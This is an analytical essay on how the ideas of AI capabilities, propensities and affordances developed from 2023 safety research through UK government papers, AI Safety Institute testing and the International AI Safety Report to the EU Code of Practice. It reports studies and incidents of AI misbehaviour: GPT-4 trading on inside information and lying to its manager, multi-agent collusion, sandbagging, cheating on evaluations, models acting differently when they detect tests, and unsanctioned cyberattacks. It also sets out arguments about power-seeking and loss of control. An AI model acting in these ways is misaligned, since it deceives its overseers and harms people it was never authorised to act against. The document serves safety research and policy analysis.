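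The asymmetry depends partly on whether people want to prove that a capability or propensity is present or that it is absent. A single unprompted break-in shows that an agent has some propensity to break in, just as a single success shows a capability. But 300 failed attempts do not prove that an agent is unable to break in, so a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous has much the same problem as one who argues that it is well behaved. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged that behavioural tests cannot conclusively show that a capability is absent. They hoped that researchers would eventually understand a model's internal workings well enough to establish, for example, that it lacks knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but they considered the methods for this to be at a very early stage.

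Testers may use elicitation in a capability test, because success under any conditions counts, but in a propensity test it would change the tendency they are trying to measure.

### GPT-4 as an insider trader

Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, who helped write the framework, had also run an early propensity test. Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* describes it as a study of whether GPT-4, under pressure, would trade illegally and then lie about it. Summit participants saw the results on 1 November 2023, a week before the framework came out.

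The researchers told GPT-4 to manage a stock portfolio for an investment firm. The market data, trades, emails from colleagues and everything else were simulated text. One email revealed a merger that was not yet public, and another said that the firm was doing badly and needed to make money. According to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*, colleagues also told the model that using insider information was illegal, and it acknowledged that it should not. The model could ask for stock recommendations, send messages or trade, but it had to explain any trade to its manager. Nobody told it to break the law or to lie.

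The researchers sampled 300 responses, according to *GPT-4 Wouldn’t Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, an article on the education company DeepLearning.AI's website. GPT-4 bought the stock in about 75% of them. In about 78% of those trades, it hid the role of the inside information from its manager, and when the researchers then asked whether it had known about the merger, it denied this about 88% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates mean that about 51% of all runs ended with an illegal trade, a misleading report and a denial.

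The researchers also varied the prompt. The last column below multiplies the two rates before it.

| Condition | Illegal trades | Concealed, among these trades | Concealed trades, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | about 75% | about 78% | about 59% |
| No email about the firm's poor performance | 10% | 61% | about 6% |
| Instructions discouraging illegal trades | about 8% | about 95% | about 8% |
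| No pressure of any kind | 0% | none to conceal | 0% |

When discouraged, GPT-4 traded so much less often that the overall share of concealed trades fell from about 59% to about 8%. The third row shows only that GPT-4 concealed the reason more often when it traded despite the instructions.

The experiment gives clear evidence that GPT-4 had the capability to deceive its manager. In some runs, it wrote out a plan to mention only public market data. The evidence about propensity is precise but narrow. The 75% figure, based on 300 responses, has a margin of error of about five percentage points, but it applies only to that one prompt, and the rate fell to zero when the researchers removed the pressure. GPT-4's propensity for insider trading therefore depended on the circumstances, and the researchers could not have reported it without naming them.

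Apollo said that the behaviour occurred "consistently", while Hobbhahn told the BBC that it was "not consistent or strategic in any sense" and "more of an accident". Both statements can be true if Apollo meant repeated runs of the same scenario and Hobbhahn meant the model's conduct in general. Hobbhahn added that the team had to search for such a scenario and that models would not act this way in most situations. The researchers chose the scenario because it produced deception, so the high rates are not representative of the model's general behaviour.

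In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) makes the more basic objection that the experiment does not show that GPT-4 formed an intention to deceive, because the prompt supplied both the role of trader and the objective of making money. Shkolnikov also points out that the researchers sampled responses with some randomness, so a sampled lie may not be the answer the model scored highest.

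The objection about intent is fair, but the result still measures propensity as Sharkey and colleagues define it, which is how a system tends to behave, regardless of where its objective came from. An operator could give a real trading agent much the same role. The objection about randomness matters more for rare behaviour. A lie in one run out of a thousand may be due to chance, but denials in 88% of cases are hard to explain that way.

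### What later tests found

Some of Apollo's later work tested capabilities rather than propensities. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o had the capabilities needed for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. Across 14 tasks, the model was good at answering questions about other people's beliefs but poor at using such knowledge when it had to act. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. The test followed the capability-first approach of Shevlane and colleagues. However, Apollo made only a modest effort to elicit the model's capabilities, so GPT-4o may have been more capable than it appeared in the tests.

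Researchers still use the insider-trading scenario. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, whose weights anyone can download. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure and ran each combination 100 times per model, for a total of 14,000 runs for single agents alone. An AI model judged the results.

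Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs. In 31.0% of runs, they also misreported the reason and kept up the deception when questioned. Onyame and colleagues also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, one recommended a strategy and one made the decision. The teams traded illegally in 68.2% of runs and kept up the deception in 62.2%. Once they had traded, single agents kept up the deception about 88% of the time and teams about 91%, so teamwork mainly made the illegal trade more likely.

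These figures cannot show whether models have become more honest since GPT-4, because the prompts and pressures differ from Apollo's and the seven models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. The comparison between single agents and teams is more informative. Software that passes one agent's output to another is scaffolding, which Sharkey and colleagues classify as an affordance. Teams connected this way made almost twice as many harmful choices as single agents, although the agents' new roles may account for some of the increase. If affordances can change what a system tends to do as well as what it can do, an audit after a change in affordances should repeat the propensity tests as well as the capability tests.

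Training can also change these tendencies. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and sustained deception by teams fell from 62% to 30% of runs. Another method reduced it from 80% to 3% under the heaviest pressure with ethical instructions.

Other researchers have tested whether propensity varies independently of capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that a model's general ability, as measured by a widely used ranking of chatbots, was only weakly related to its propensity to choose dangerous options. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet ranked high in ability but had a much lower propensity score than most of the models ranked above it. In the simulated crimes of *VirtualCrime* (2026), two other Claude models carried out their actions almost equally well but differed widely in their tendency to cause excessive harm. Both often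 refused to answer when interrogated afterwards, so their refusals did not show which model had behaved worse.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises an easier method, in which testers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. The paper argues that the answers do not support conclusions about how an agent will behave in deployment. Without questionnaires, researchers have to build realistic situations, which is difficult. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) says measuring propensities remains challenging for this reason, and includes only one propensity test, on honesty.

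There is also no agreed way to turn test results into a general measure of a propensity. For capabilities, researchers can borrow a statistical model from school examinations, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the candidate's ability and the difficulty of the question. This lets them predict performance on new questions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that most measures of propensity are averages over the situations tested. It proposes a similar statistical model for propensities and tries it on four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. These traits are much easier to test safely than a tendency to deceive or to break into computers.

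Even a good measure could become misleading if developers trained models to score well on it. In July 2026, Apollo Research noted that visible misbehaviour was declining in leading models and asked whether the models were becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believed a grader would reward. It found that the reinforcement learning used to build commercial models, which rewards them for good results, made them seek rewards more.

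## UK government papers and the AI Safety Institute

In October 2023, the UK government published two papers for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Apollo Research presented its insider-trading experiment. One is a discussion paper on the risks of advanced AI, and the other describes safety practices for the companies that build it. Neither set government policy, but both distinguished what an AI system can do from what it is inclined to do. The discussion paper uses the term "disposition", while the guidance for companies uses "controllability".

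### Disposition and capability

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* groups risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control. People could lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI systems, because this is cheaper or because competitors do it, until taking the decisions back costs too much. They could also lose control if AI systems actively increased their own influence. According to the government, a system would need both the disposition to take actions that reduce human control and the capabilities to succeed "in the face of countermeasures" to do this.

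The mention of countermeasures makes a model's capability depend on the defences it faces. A coding agent that can break into a neglected server may fail against a company that monitors its network, so people can reduce the risk by improving security as well as by changing the model.

The disposition could come from a person who gives the system a harmful objective, such as preserving itself. It could also come from a goal that nobody intended. The argument for this second possibility has four steps:

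1. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AI system does not pursue unintended goals, and researchers have observed many examples in the laboratory.
2. Many possible goals would be easier to achieve if people had less control over the system. For example, an agent that aims to keep a program running has a reason to stop an engineer from switching off the server.
3. Future systems may consistently take actions that advance their goals.
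4. Such a system might therefore act to reduce human control without any instruction to do so.

The third step is the least certain because it requires a model to keep the same goal across conversations, and the government wrote only that future systems "may" do this. A model that drops its goal after one conversation has little reason to prevent a shutdown next week.

The word "disposition" covers more than misalignment, because a disposition can also come from instructions. An agent that obeys a terrorist may be following instructions as its developer trained it to do.

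The paper lists early signs of capabilities for manipulation, cyber offence and autonomous replication. One sign of manipulation is that language models tend to answer as though they shared the user's views, and larger models do this more. This is a tendency, but it is also fair evidence of a capability, since a model could hardly agree with users so reliably without predicting their opinions.

To cause a catastrophe, the system would also need some control over, for example, military or financial systems, which people could give it or it could obtain itself. Apollo Research would call this an affordance. The discussion paper gives it no name and does not count it as one of the two requirements.

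The government reported disagreement about both requirements. Some researchers doubted that anyone could assess hypothetical scenarios of this kind, while others regarded this one as the default result of current AI development. The paper cites the linguist Emily Bender for the first view and the computer scientist Stuart Russell for the second. Some experts expected highly capable general-purpose agents soon, and some doubted that they would ever be possible. Others thought that such agents would be easy to control, or that the debate distracted from harm that AI was already doing.

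### Bias as an alignment problem

The discussion paper also applies the idea of alignment to discrimination by models that have learned stereotypes from their training data. The government wrote that this "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem", because the systems behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Shevlane and colleagues had kept tests for bias separate from their own proposal, which concerned extreme harm. The government's remark puts a hiring model that penalises women in the same category as an agent that resists being shut down. A good argument for this is that both models could behave otherwise, so both behaviours are propensities.

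However, "ways their developers did not intend" also covers plain mistakes. Elsewhere, the government's examples of misaligned systems already in use include medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients. Such an algorithm may just lack the capability to diagnose well. Shevlane and colleagues had mostly excluded harm from incompetence, but the discussion paper groups it with harmful tendencies. The glossary doesn't clarify the difference, since it defines "capabilities" and "alignment" but not "disposition".

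### Controllability

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, dated 27 October 2023, describes nine practices for leading AI companies. In it, the UK government called capabilities "the key driver of risk" but recommended testing models for controllability issues, societal harms such as bias, and security weaknesses as well as for dangerous capabilities. This list separates bias from controllability, although the discussion paper treats bias as an alignment problem.

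The government defined controllability issues as propensities of models to use their capabilities "in ways that neither the models' users nor the models' developers want". This closely resembles the description of alignment evaluations by Shevlane and colleagues, who wrote of a model's propensity to apply its capabilities for harm. The British definition, however, is based on whether users or developers want the behaviour rather than whether it is harmful.

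Suppose a coding agent breaks into a website to fetch a table of prices. Under the British definition, the agent has a controllability issue if neither the user nor the developer wanted a break-in. If a criminal asked for the break-in, the case counts as misuse instead, because the user wanted it. Shevlane and colleagues, by contrast, had made resistance to malicious users part of alignment. The British definition is broader in one respect, because it includes merely annoying behaviour, such as rewriting code that nobody asked the agent to touch.

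A footnote adds that controllability is "sometimes referred to as 'alignment' or 'steerability'", so the officials knew the researchers' term and chose another, without explaining why. The three words are not really synonyms. A perfectly steerable model would follow a criminal's directions as readily as anyone else's. But the discussion paper's glossary defines alignment in terms of human values as well as intentions, and those values may require a model to refuse such directions.

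The government's example of a controllability issue, autonomous replication and adaptation, does not fit the definition, because the government explained it as "capabilities that could allow a model to copy and run itself" on other computers. Shevlane and colleagues had listed self-proliferation among the dangerous capabilities, and ARC had tested for it by giving GPT-4 the task. To test a model's propensity to replicate, evaluators would have to give it an unrelated task, leave it the means to copy itself, and see whether it did.

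Replication matters for control because a model with copies on other people's computers is hard to shut down. But a company that followed the example could test whether its model can replicate, and then report that it had assessed controllability, without learning anything about what the model tends to do.

The word "affordances" appears in two senses. In a list of five stages at which companies may need safeguards, it means additions to a model, such as tools or internet access. These additions come between large-scale release and irreversible steps such as open-sourcing. The government also suggested a new risk assessment when a model gains access to tools or plug-ins. Apollo Research soon made a similar recommendation, for audits when a model's affordances change.

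In the other sense, the affordances belong to the developer. The government wrote that a developer has "significantly more affordances" for dealing with misuse if it keeps a model on its own servers and lets customers send it requests, because it can see how people use the model. The officials were evidently comfortable with the word but had not yet used it to name a category of risk.

### Reviewers and citations

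Two of the eight people who reviewed the discussion paper, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, had co-written "Model evaluation for extreme risks" five months earlier. Either of them could have suggested pairing disposition with capability. However, the reviewers only commented on the paper, and the government stated that it does not represent their views. The government also updated the paper in April 2025, so a phrase in the current version may have been added after the summit.

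For the argument about disposition, the paper cites earlier works: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a 2022 report on power-seeking AI by Joseph Carlsmith, and the 2022 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on the alignment problem. It cites Shevlane and colleagues only once, on the limits of testing. Shevlane and colleagues had also relied on Ngo's paper, so the two documents may resemble each other because of a common source.

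None of the seven footnotes in the guidance for companies cites the 2023 paper, but one cites another paper led by Markus Anderljung. Like Bengio, Anderljung co-wrote the 2023 paper and later helped lead the drafting of the Code. The government thanked ARC, where Christiano worked, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Anderljung worked, and showed the document to AI companies before publishing it. These connections and the close match in wording make it likely that the definition of controllability came from the 2023 paper or from people who had discussed it. The source of "affordances" is less clear, because the government did not thank Apollo Research.

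### What the institute set out to test

The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit, where 28 signatories also agreed the Bletchley Declaration. Wording from the declaration later reappeared in EU law. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that AISI would evaluate "abilities and tendencies that might lead to loss of control", such as deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously and adapting to human attempts to intervene. A box on priorities in the same document repeats the three examples but describes them only as abilities.

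In February 2024, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* defined evaluations as "assessing the capabilities of an advanced AI system". The institute planned to test four areas: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the safeguards developers build into their models.

AISI's work covered more than this definition. In one experiment, AISI gave a language model profiles of teenagers and had it recommend careers in the role of a friend. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When AISI changed only the parents' wealth, the figures were 13% and 74%. The model could recommend either career, so the experiment measured a propensity. AISI classed the experiment as research on societal impacts.

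Two demonstrations for the summit also differed in this way. METR's tested capability, because researchers instructed an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one attempt, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted an email, but failed to finish setting up an email account and a fake university website. In Apollo's demonstration, GPT-4 traded on inside information without being told to. AISI gave the rate of illegal trades as 70%, slightly below the roughly 75% reported elsewhere, and cautioned that a single example does not show how likely such behaviour is in real use.

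In May 2024, AISI reported tests of leading models in which it scored responses for compliance, correctness and completion (AISI, 2024). Correct answers and completed tasks are evidence of capability. Compliance with harmful requests is a propensity, but none of the three scores was designed to detect an agent that does harm without being asked.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) still described the aim as measuring capabilities that may pose risks. The institute was piloting three tiers of tests, starting with automated tests that took a few days. If these suggested a relevant increase in capability, testers spent one to two weeks on closer testing, and a large jump could lead to several weeks of testing by experts. A model with ordinary skills but an unusual tendency to misuse them might therefore never have reached the second tier.

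AISI sometimes broke a model's safeguards before measuring what it could do, so that refusals would not hide its skills. It also cited new tools, such as web search, as a reason for retesting a model after release. This is close to Apollo's advice on affordances, though AISI did not use the word there. A month later, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* again described AISI's work as measuring "potentially dangerous AI capabilities".

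The institute emphasised capability partly because it chose areas in which a government has special expertise, such as national security, and these favour questions like whether a model could help somebody build a chemical weapon. It also had staff who knew about alignment evaluations. By May 2024, it had appointed Jade Leung, who had also co-written the 2023 paper, as its chief technology officer. That paper had recommended starting with capability.

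### Testing for unprompted behaviour

The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. AISI's first blog post about its own alignment evaluations appeared on 26 November 2025 and covered three Anthropic models, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, though the tests must have started somewhat earlier. Apollo had carried out the 2023 trading demonstration, so the institute seems to have taken about two years to make such tests a distinct part of its own programme.

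AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises its tests of more than 30 models. The self-replication tests measured capability. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 tests, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there. The tests were simplified, so the models would probably have done worse in real conditions.

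AISI defined self-replication as making copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so" but still called it a capability, much as the government had in 2023. The success rates measure only the skills such behaviour would require. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

AISI did search for another unprompted behaviour, sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Models had already shown that they could sandbag when told to. An automated monitor then checked more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests for signs that models had planned to do so unprompted, and found none. If the runs were independent and the monitor missed nothing, the true rate is probably below about 0.11% (3/2,700). But the monitor looked for written statements of intention, and AISI acknowledged that models might be sandbagging in ways it could not detect. In a few cases, models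 noticed that they were being tested and acted differently.

The report also compares capability with resistance to misuse. Scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models withstood attempts to get harmful answers. AISI attributed the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards. This supports measuring capability and resistance to misuse separately, although a finished product's safeguards may include filters as well as the model's own tendency to refuse.

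By then, AISI was using "affordances" roughly as Apollo Research does. It classified more than 1,000 publicly listed connections between AI models and financial software by the "tools and affordances" each gives a model. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connections increasingly let models carry out transactions instead of only reading data. AISI relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not check whether the connections worked as claimed.

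Unprompted behaviour became a regular subject in 2026. In April, AISI described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research and studies which circumstances lead them to act against users' intentions. That month it also reported that an agent in a closed test environment had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating is a tendency, but it also distorts capability scores, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can pass without the skill the test is meant to measure.

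AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an attack in that test. The incident is direct evidence that a model can take harmful action its operators did not authorise. It is weaker evidence for the disposition the government described in 2023, because an agent may attack a computer to finish a task without any wider aim of reducing human control.

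On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target gets from another supplier.

This does not show whether Astra has a stronger disposition to attack. An attack also takes skill, so the earlier models could have tried just as often and failed more. Comparing their dispositions would require knowing how often each model attempted an attack, whether or not it succeeded.

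## The International AI Safety Report from 2024 to 2026

The governments at the Bletchley summit also agreed to support an international report on the science of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped lead the drafting of the Code, has chaired every edition. Independent experts write the report, and a panel with members from about 30 countries, the EU and the UN comments on it. AISI helps run the secretariat. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies.

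The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributors. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96, and the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had over 100. When discussing loss of control, the contributors mostly pair what an AI system can do with what it tends to do, and treat its surroundings as a further influence. The interim edition used the word "affordances" to explain capabilities rather than to name a separate source of risk.

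### The dates beside those of the Code

| Date | International report | Code |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | |
| November 2024 | | First draft |
| 5 December 2024 | Experts finish writing the first full report | |
| December 2024 | | Second draft |
| January 2025 | First full report | |
| March 2025 | | Third draft |
| July 2025 | | Final Code |
| October 2025 | Update on capabilities and risks | |
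| February 2026 | Second report | |

Only the interim report was public before the Code's first draft. The experts were still writing the first full report when that draft came out, so each group could have read or heard about the other's work. Once the full report was published, the drafters could have used it for their third draft and the final text.

The October update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and the second report both came too late to influence the Code, though the Code could have influenced them. The second report appeared on 3 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

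### Affordances as part of capability

According to Bengio's interim report, AI researchers have no widely accepted definition of "capability", partly because they cannot observe a capability directly. They can observe only a system's behaviour, which the report defines as what the system actually does or outputs and the context in which it does so. From many such observations, they form an impression of what the system could do.

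The experts cite the framework by Sharkey and colleagues for this point. Their definition of behaviour closely matches the framework's, and both include the context. Given the citation and the similar wording, the experts almost certainly borrowed the definition.

In the same paragraph, the experts describe affordances as "the tools and resources" that a system can access in its environment. For example, a system gains affordances when somebody connects it to the internet and gives it a web browser. Sharkey and colleagues had also defined affordances as resources in the environment, but here the experts cite a survey of AI agents by Wang and colleagues instead. The experts had evidently read Sharkey and colleagues' framework, so they may well have found the word there. They could also have got it from British officials, who had used it in October 2023 and whose institute hosted the secretariat.

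The experts add that internet access effectively expands the system's capabilities. For Sharkey and colleagues, this would be true of contextual and reachable capabilities but not absolute ones. The interim report does not make this distinction. Its glossary defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them, and has no entry for affordance or propensity.

In this account, affordances therefore help determine capabilities and are not a separate third factor. This is simpler than Apollo's scheme, but it makes a change in a system's tools harder to distinguish from a change in the model itself. If a coding agent breaks into a server after its operator gives it a browser, its capabilities have grown under this definition, even though nobody has retrained the model.

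### What it would take to lose control

In November 2025, *The Loss of Control Playbook* found that neither AI research nor other safety-critical industries offered enough support for a common, clear definition of loss of control. The interim report describes loss of control as a future scenario in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm.

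The UK government had named two requirements for AI systems to reduce human control actively, a disposition and the capabilities to succeed. In 2024, the international experts instead described factors that could make loss of control more likely:

- **Unintended objectives:** A system may achieve its objective in a way its developer did not want. Chatbots, for example, receive better ratings for agreeing with users.
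- **Power-seeking:** In mathematical models, many goal-directed agents have a "tendency" to gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, because this helps them achieve their goals.
- **Delegation:** Economic pressure may lead people to hand over important decisions, including in government, the armed forces and the courts.
- **Particular capabilities:** These include exploiting software flaws, persuading people, automating AI research, and replicating and adapting autonomously.

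Unintended objectives and power-seeking are matters of propensity. Delegation gives a system opportunities to act, which Apollo would call affordances. The experts therefore covered all three of the Code's ideas, but they did not group them under these names or claim that a system would need all three.

The report cites Shevlane and colleagues for the capabilities, and their list of nine includes all four. It also cites Apollo's insider-trading experiment as one of several cases in which AI systems learned to "systematically induce false beliefs" without being prompted to. The word "systematically" is stronger than what Marius Hobbhahn, a co-author of the study, had told the BBC.

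The International AI Safety Report left open whether more capable systems would be harder to control. Such systems can find more ways to satisfy an objective without doing what the developer wanted. However, some recent systems had been more capable and more controllable, because developers had better tools for training and overseeing them. Developers therefore cannot predict from a rise in capability alone how a system's tendencies will change.

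Bengio's 2025 report argues that if a system is "sufficiently capable" and training leads it to develop the wrong goals, these goals will disproportionately lead to "control-undermining behaviour". As in the British discussion paper, the reasoning is that most goals are easier to achieve without human interference.

The experts used the example of a dog to explain how training might produce such a system. If its owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa, the dog may learn to stay off the sofa only when the owner is at home. A sufficiently capable AI system might similarly learn to behave well only when somebody will notice. The experts called this at least a theoretical possibility, and wrote that the evidence so far showed little about how likely it was.

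They also raised two objections to the mathematical argument. First, some of the main mathematical models wrongly assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to generalise from its training in any possible way. Second, and more fundamentally, researchers do not understand well what it means for a language model to have goals and cannot observe those goals directly. The second objection is weaker against propensity as Apollo defines it, because testers can count how often a model disables its monitoring without knowing whether it has goals.

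The two conditions apply only to systems that actively undermine control. The experts also mention "passive" loss of control, which occurs without such behaviour. In one example, described in the British discussion paper, people hand over too many decisions to AI systems. Passive loss of control requires no harmful propensity, so a test for power-seeking would not detect this risk. The experts noted that researchers had studied passive scenarios particularly little.

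By 2026, the International AI Safety Report had begun using the word "propensity", and its chapter on loss of control pairs "capabilities and propensities". ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the report as saying that loss of control becomes more likely if systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with the intentions of "developers, users, or society more broadly". In this wording, misalignment raises the risk of loss of control but is not strictly required for it.

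The 2024 glossary defined alignment only by the developer's values and intentions, so an agent that manipulates voters because its developer wants it to is aligned. Under the 2026 wording, the same agent can count as misaligned because its goals conflict with society's.

### Disagreement about the risk

In 2024, the experts reported broad agreement that the AI systems known at the time posed no significant risk of loss of control because their capabilities were limited. Opinion was divided about more capable future systems. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. They had no agreed method for estimating the probability. The experts wrote that opinion could offer some guidance but could not replace research.

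The 2025 report calls the probability of loss of control "particularly contested" compared with several other risks, and attributes this partly to evidence that is hard to interpret and extrapolate from. The experts wanted research on which capabilities loss of control would require, as well as observations of misalignment in existing systems. They considered evidence from independent evaluators especially valuable because companies have an economic interest in how their own systems perform. In 2026, according to ASIS, expert opinion on loss of control still ranged from implausible to sufficiently likely.

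Several hundred researchers and developers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim report notes that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control, but the 2025 report lists loss of control among the concerns that led people to sign. This concern may have motivated many signatories, but the statement itself does not show that it did.

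Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative on the panel, recorded his concern that the interim report's overall tone was too negative and could give the impression that the outlook was bleak whatever people did.

### What tests cannot establish

The interim report also draws the distinction between capability and propensity in its discussion of testing, though it uses neither word there. It says red-teaming shows only "whether" a model can produce some output, not to what extent it will do so in the real world or how harmful that would be.

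Tests before release can also understate what a model will be able to do a few months later, because developers and users often find better ways to use it. Many such improvements raised benchmark scores more than training with five times as much computation would have, and some more than training with twenty times as much. They are cheap enough that people with few resources can make them too.

Other tests overstate capability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but the model ranked much lower under other conditions, such as when compared with people who had passed on their first attempt. Some lawyers who relied on it in their work faced severe professional consequences for its errors, such as inaccurate citations.

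The experts called existing tests "spot checks" that give no quantitative guarantees. Computer scientists could not promise that a general-purpose system would never do a particular thing. Some tests also require access to a model's weights or training details, which companies did not always give to outside auditors.

Assessments also go out of date quickly. After the experts had finished writing the 2025 report, OpenAI announced early results for its model o3. Bengio added a note that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that he had thought out of reach until recently. He wrote that readers should bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts assessed the risks.

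In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Models' ability to recognize tests also undermines tests of propensity, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

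### What the citations show

The interim report's citations show that its writers knew the research from which the terms may have come. They cite Apollo's framework, the 2023 paper on extreme risks, the report by Kinniment and colleagues on autonomous replication, and the paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues on the alignment problem. Shevlane and colleagues and the UK government had both drawn on Ngo's paper, and one of its three authors, Sören Mindermann, was the scientific lead of the interim and 2025 editions. Some similarities between these documents may therefore go back to that paper.

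This does not show that the Code's drafters took the distinction from the international report. The interim report uses the word "affordances" but does not list it with capabilities and propensities as a source of risk, so drafters who used that report would still have had to take the grouping from elsewhere or devise it themselves. Apollo's framework is a closer match because it already had all three categories.

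The drafters also classified risks differently from the report. In the 2025 report, loss of control is a risk from malfunctions, while "systemic risks" include unemployment, market concentration and environmental damage. A note in the report states that the AI Act uses the term differently. In the Code, loss of control is a systemic risk, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out.

The phrase "capabilities and propensities" in the 2026 edition has several possible sources. The Code had used both words seven months earlier, and Bengio had co-written the 2023 paper that also used them. Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, who co-wrote the framework, was in the report's writing group, and Marius Hobbhahn, who also co-wrote the framework, was an informal reviewer. The writers therefore did not need the Code to learn the terms.

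## How the terms entered the EU Code

When work on the Code began in October 2024, EU law already referred to the alignment problem. The wording came from a diplomatic statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), in which governments named two possible causes of substantial risk: "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

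The same fourteen-word phrase appears in recital 110 of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Recital 110* reproduces in full. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles, which explain the law and help courts interpret it but impose no duties. A match of this length is strong evidence of copying, and the lawmakers also attributed the concern to "international approaches". They did not name the declaration, so both texts could have taken the phrase from a third, but the declaration is by far the most likely source.

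The phrase pairs misuse with misalignment, as Shevlane and colleagues had done earlier in 2023, but it does not distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do. The recital contains neither "propensity" nor "affordance", so the drafters of the Code must have found those words elsewhere.

Article 56(1) of the Act calls for codes of practice to take international approaches into account. The drafters took this to include "standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes, or standard-setting organisations". On that reading, the British institute's vocabulary was among the approaches they were meant to consider. A paper by a private organisation such as Apollo Research fits that description less well, but the drafters wrote that the literature on AI governance had also informed them.

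### Definitions in the first draft

The Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening meeting. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the independent experts leading the four working groups had prepared it. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already sorts the sources of systemic risk into three groups:

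- **Dangerous model capabilities** are capabilities that may cause systemic risk. The drafters added that many of them are also important for beneficial uses.
- **Dangerous model propensities** are "model characteristics beyond capabilities that may cause systemic risk".
- **Model affordances and socio-technical context** are factors beyond capabilities and propensities that may influence the systemic risks a model poses. They include specific inputs, configurations and "contextual elements".

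The drafters defined propensities and affordances mostly by what they are not. Propensities are characteristics beyond capabilities, which read literally could include a model's number of parameters. Sharkey and colleagues had avoided this problem by defining a propensity as a tendency. The affordance group covers everything else, including how vulnerable society is and how attackers compare with defenders.

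The drafters nevertheless understood the researchers' distinction. They listed deception among the capabilities and a "tendency to deceive" among the propensities, which makes sense only if being able to deceive differs from being inclined to.

The drafters cited no research for the three groups. At the end of the draft, they credited existing best practices, the consultation, a workshop with providers, several international texts including the Bletchley Declaration and, "most importantly, the AI Act itself". They also included open questions about which risks to add to the list and how to choose them, but none about the division into three groups. They may have considered the division uncontroversial.

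In December 2024, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added that propensities "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviors or patterns". This brought the definition closer to Apollo's. The group names changed as well:

| November 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model capabilities | Model capabilities | Model capabilities |
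| Dangerous model propensities | Model propensities | Model propensities |
| Model affordances and socio-technical context | Model affordances and deployment context | Model affordances and other systemic risk sources |

Shevlane and colleagues used the term "dangerous capabilities" in their 2023 paper, so the first draft's wording is closer to that paper than the final Code's is.

### What the Act and ISO 31000 can explain

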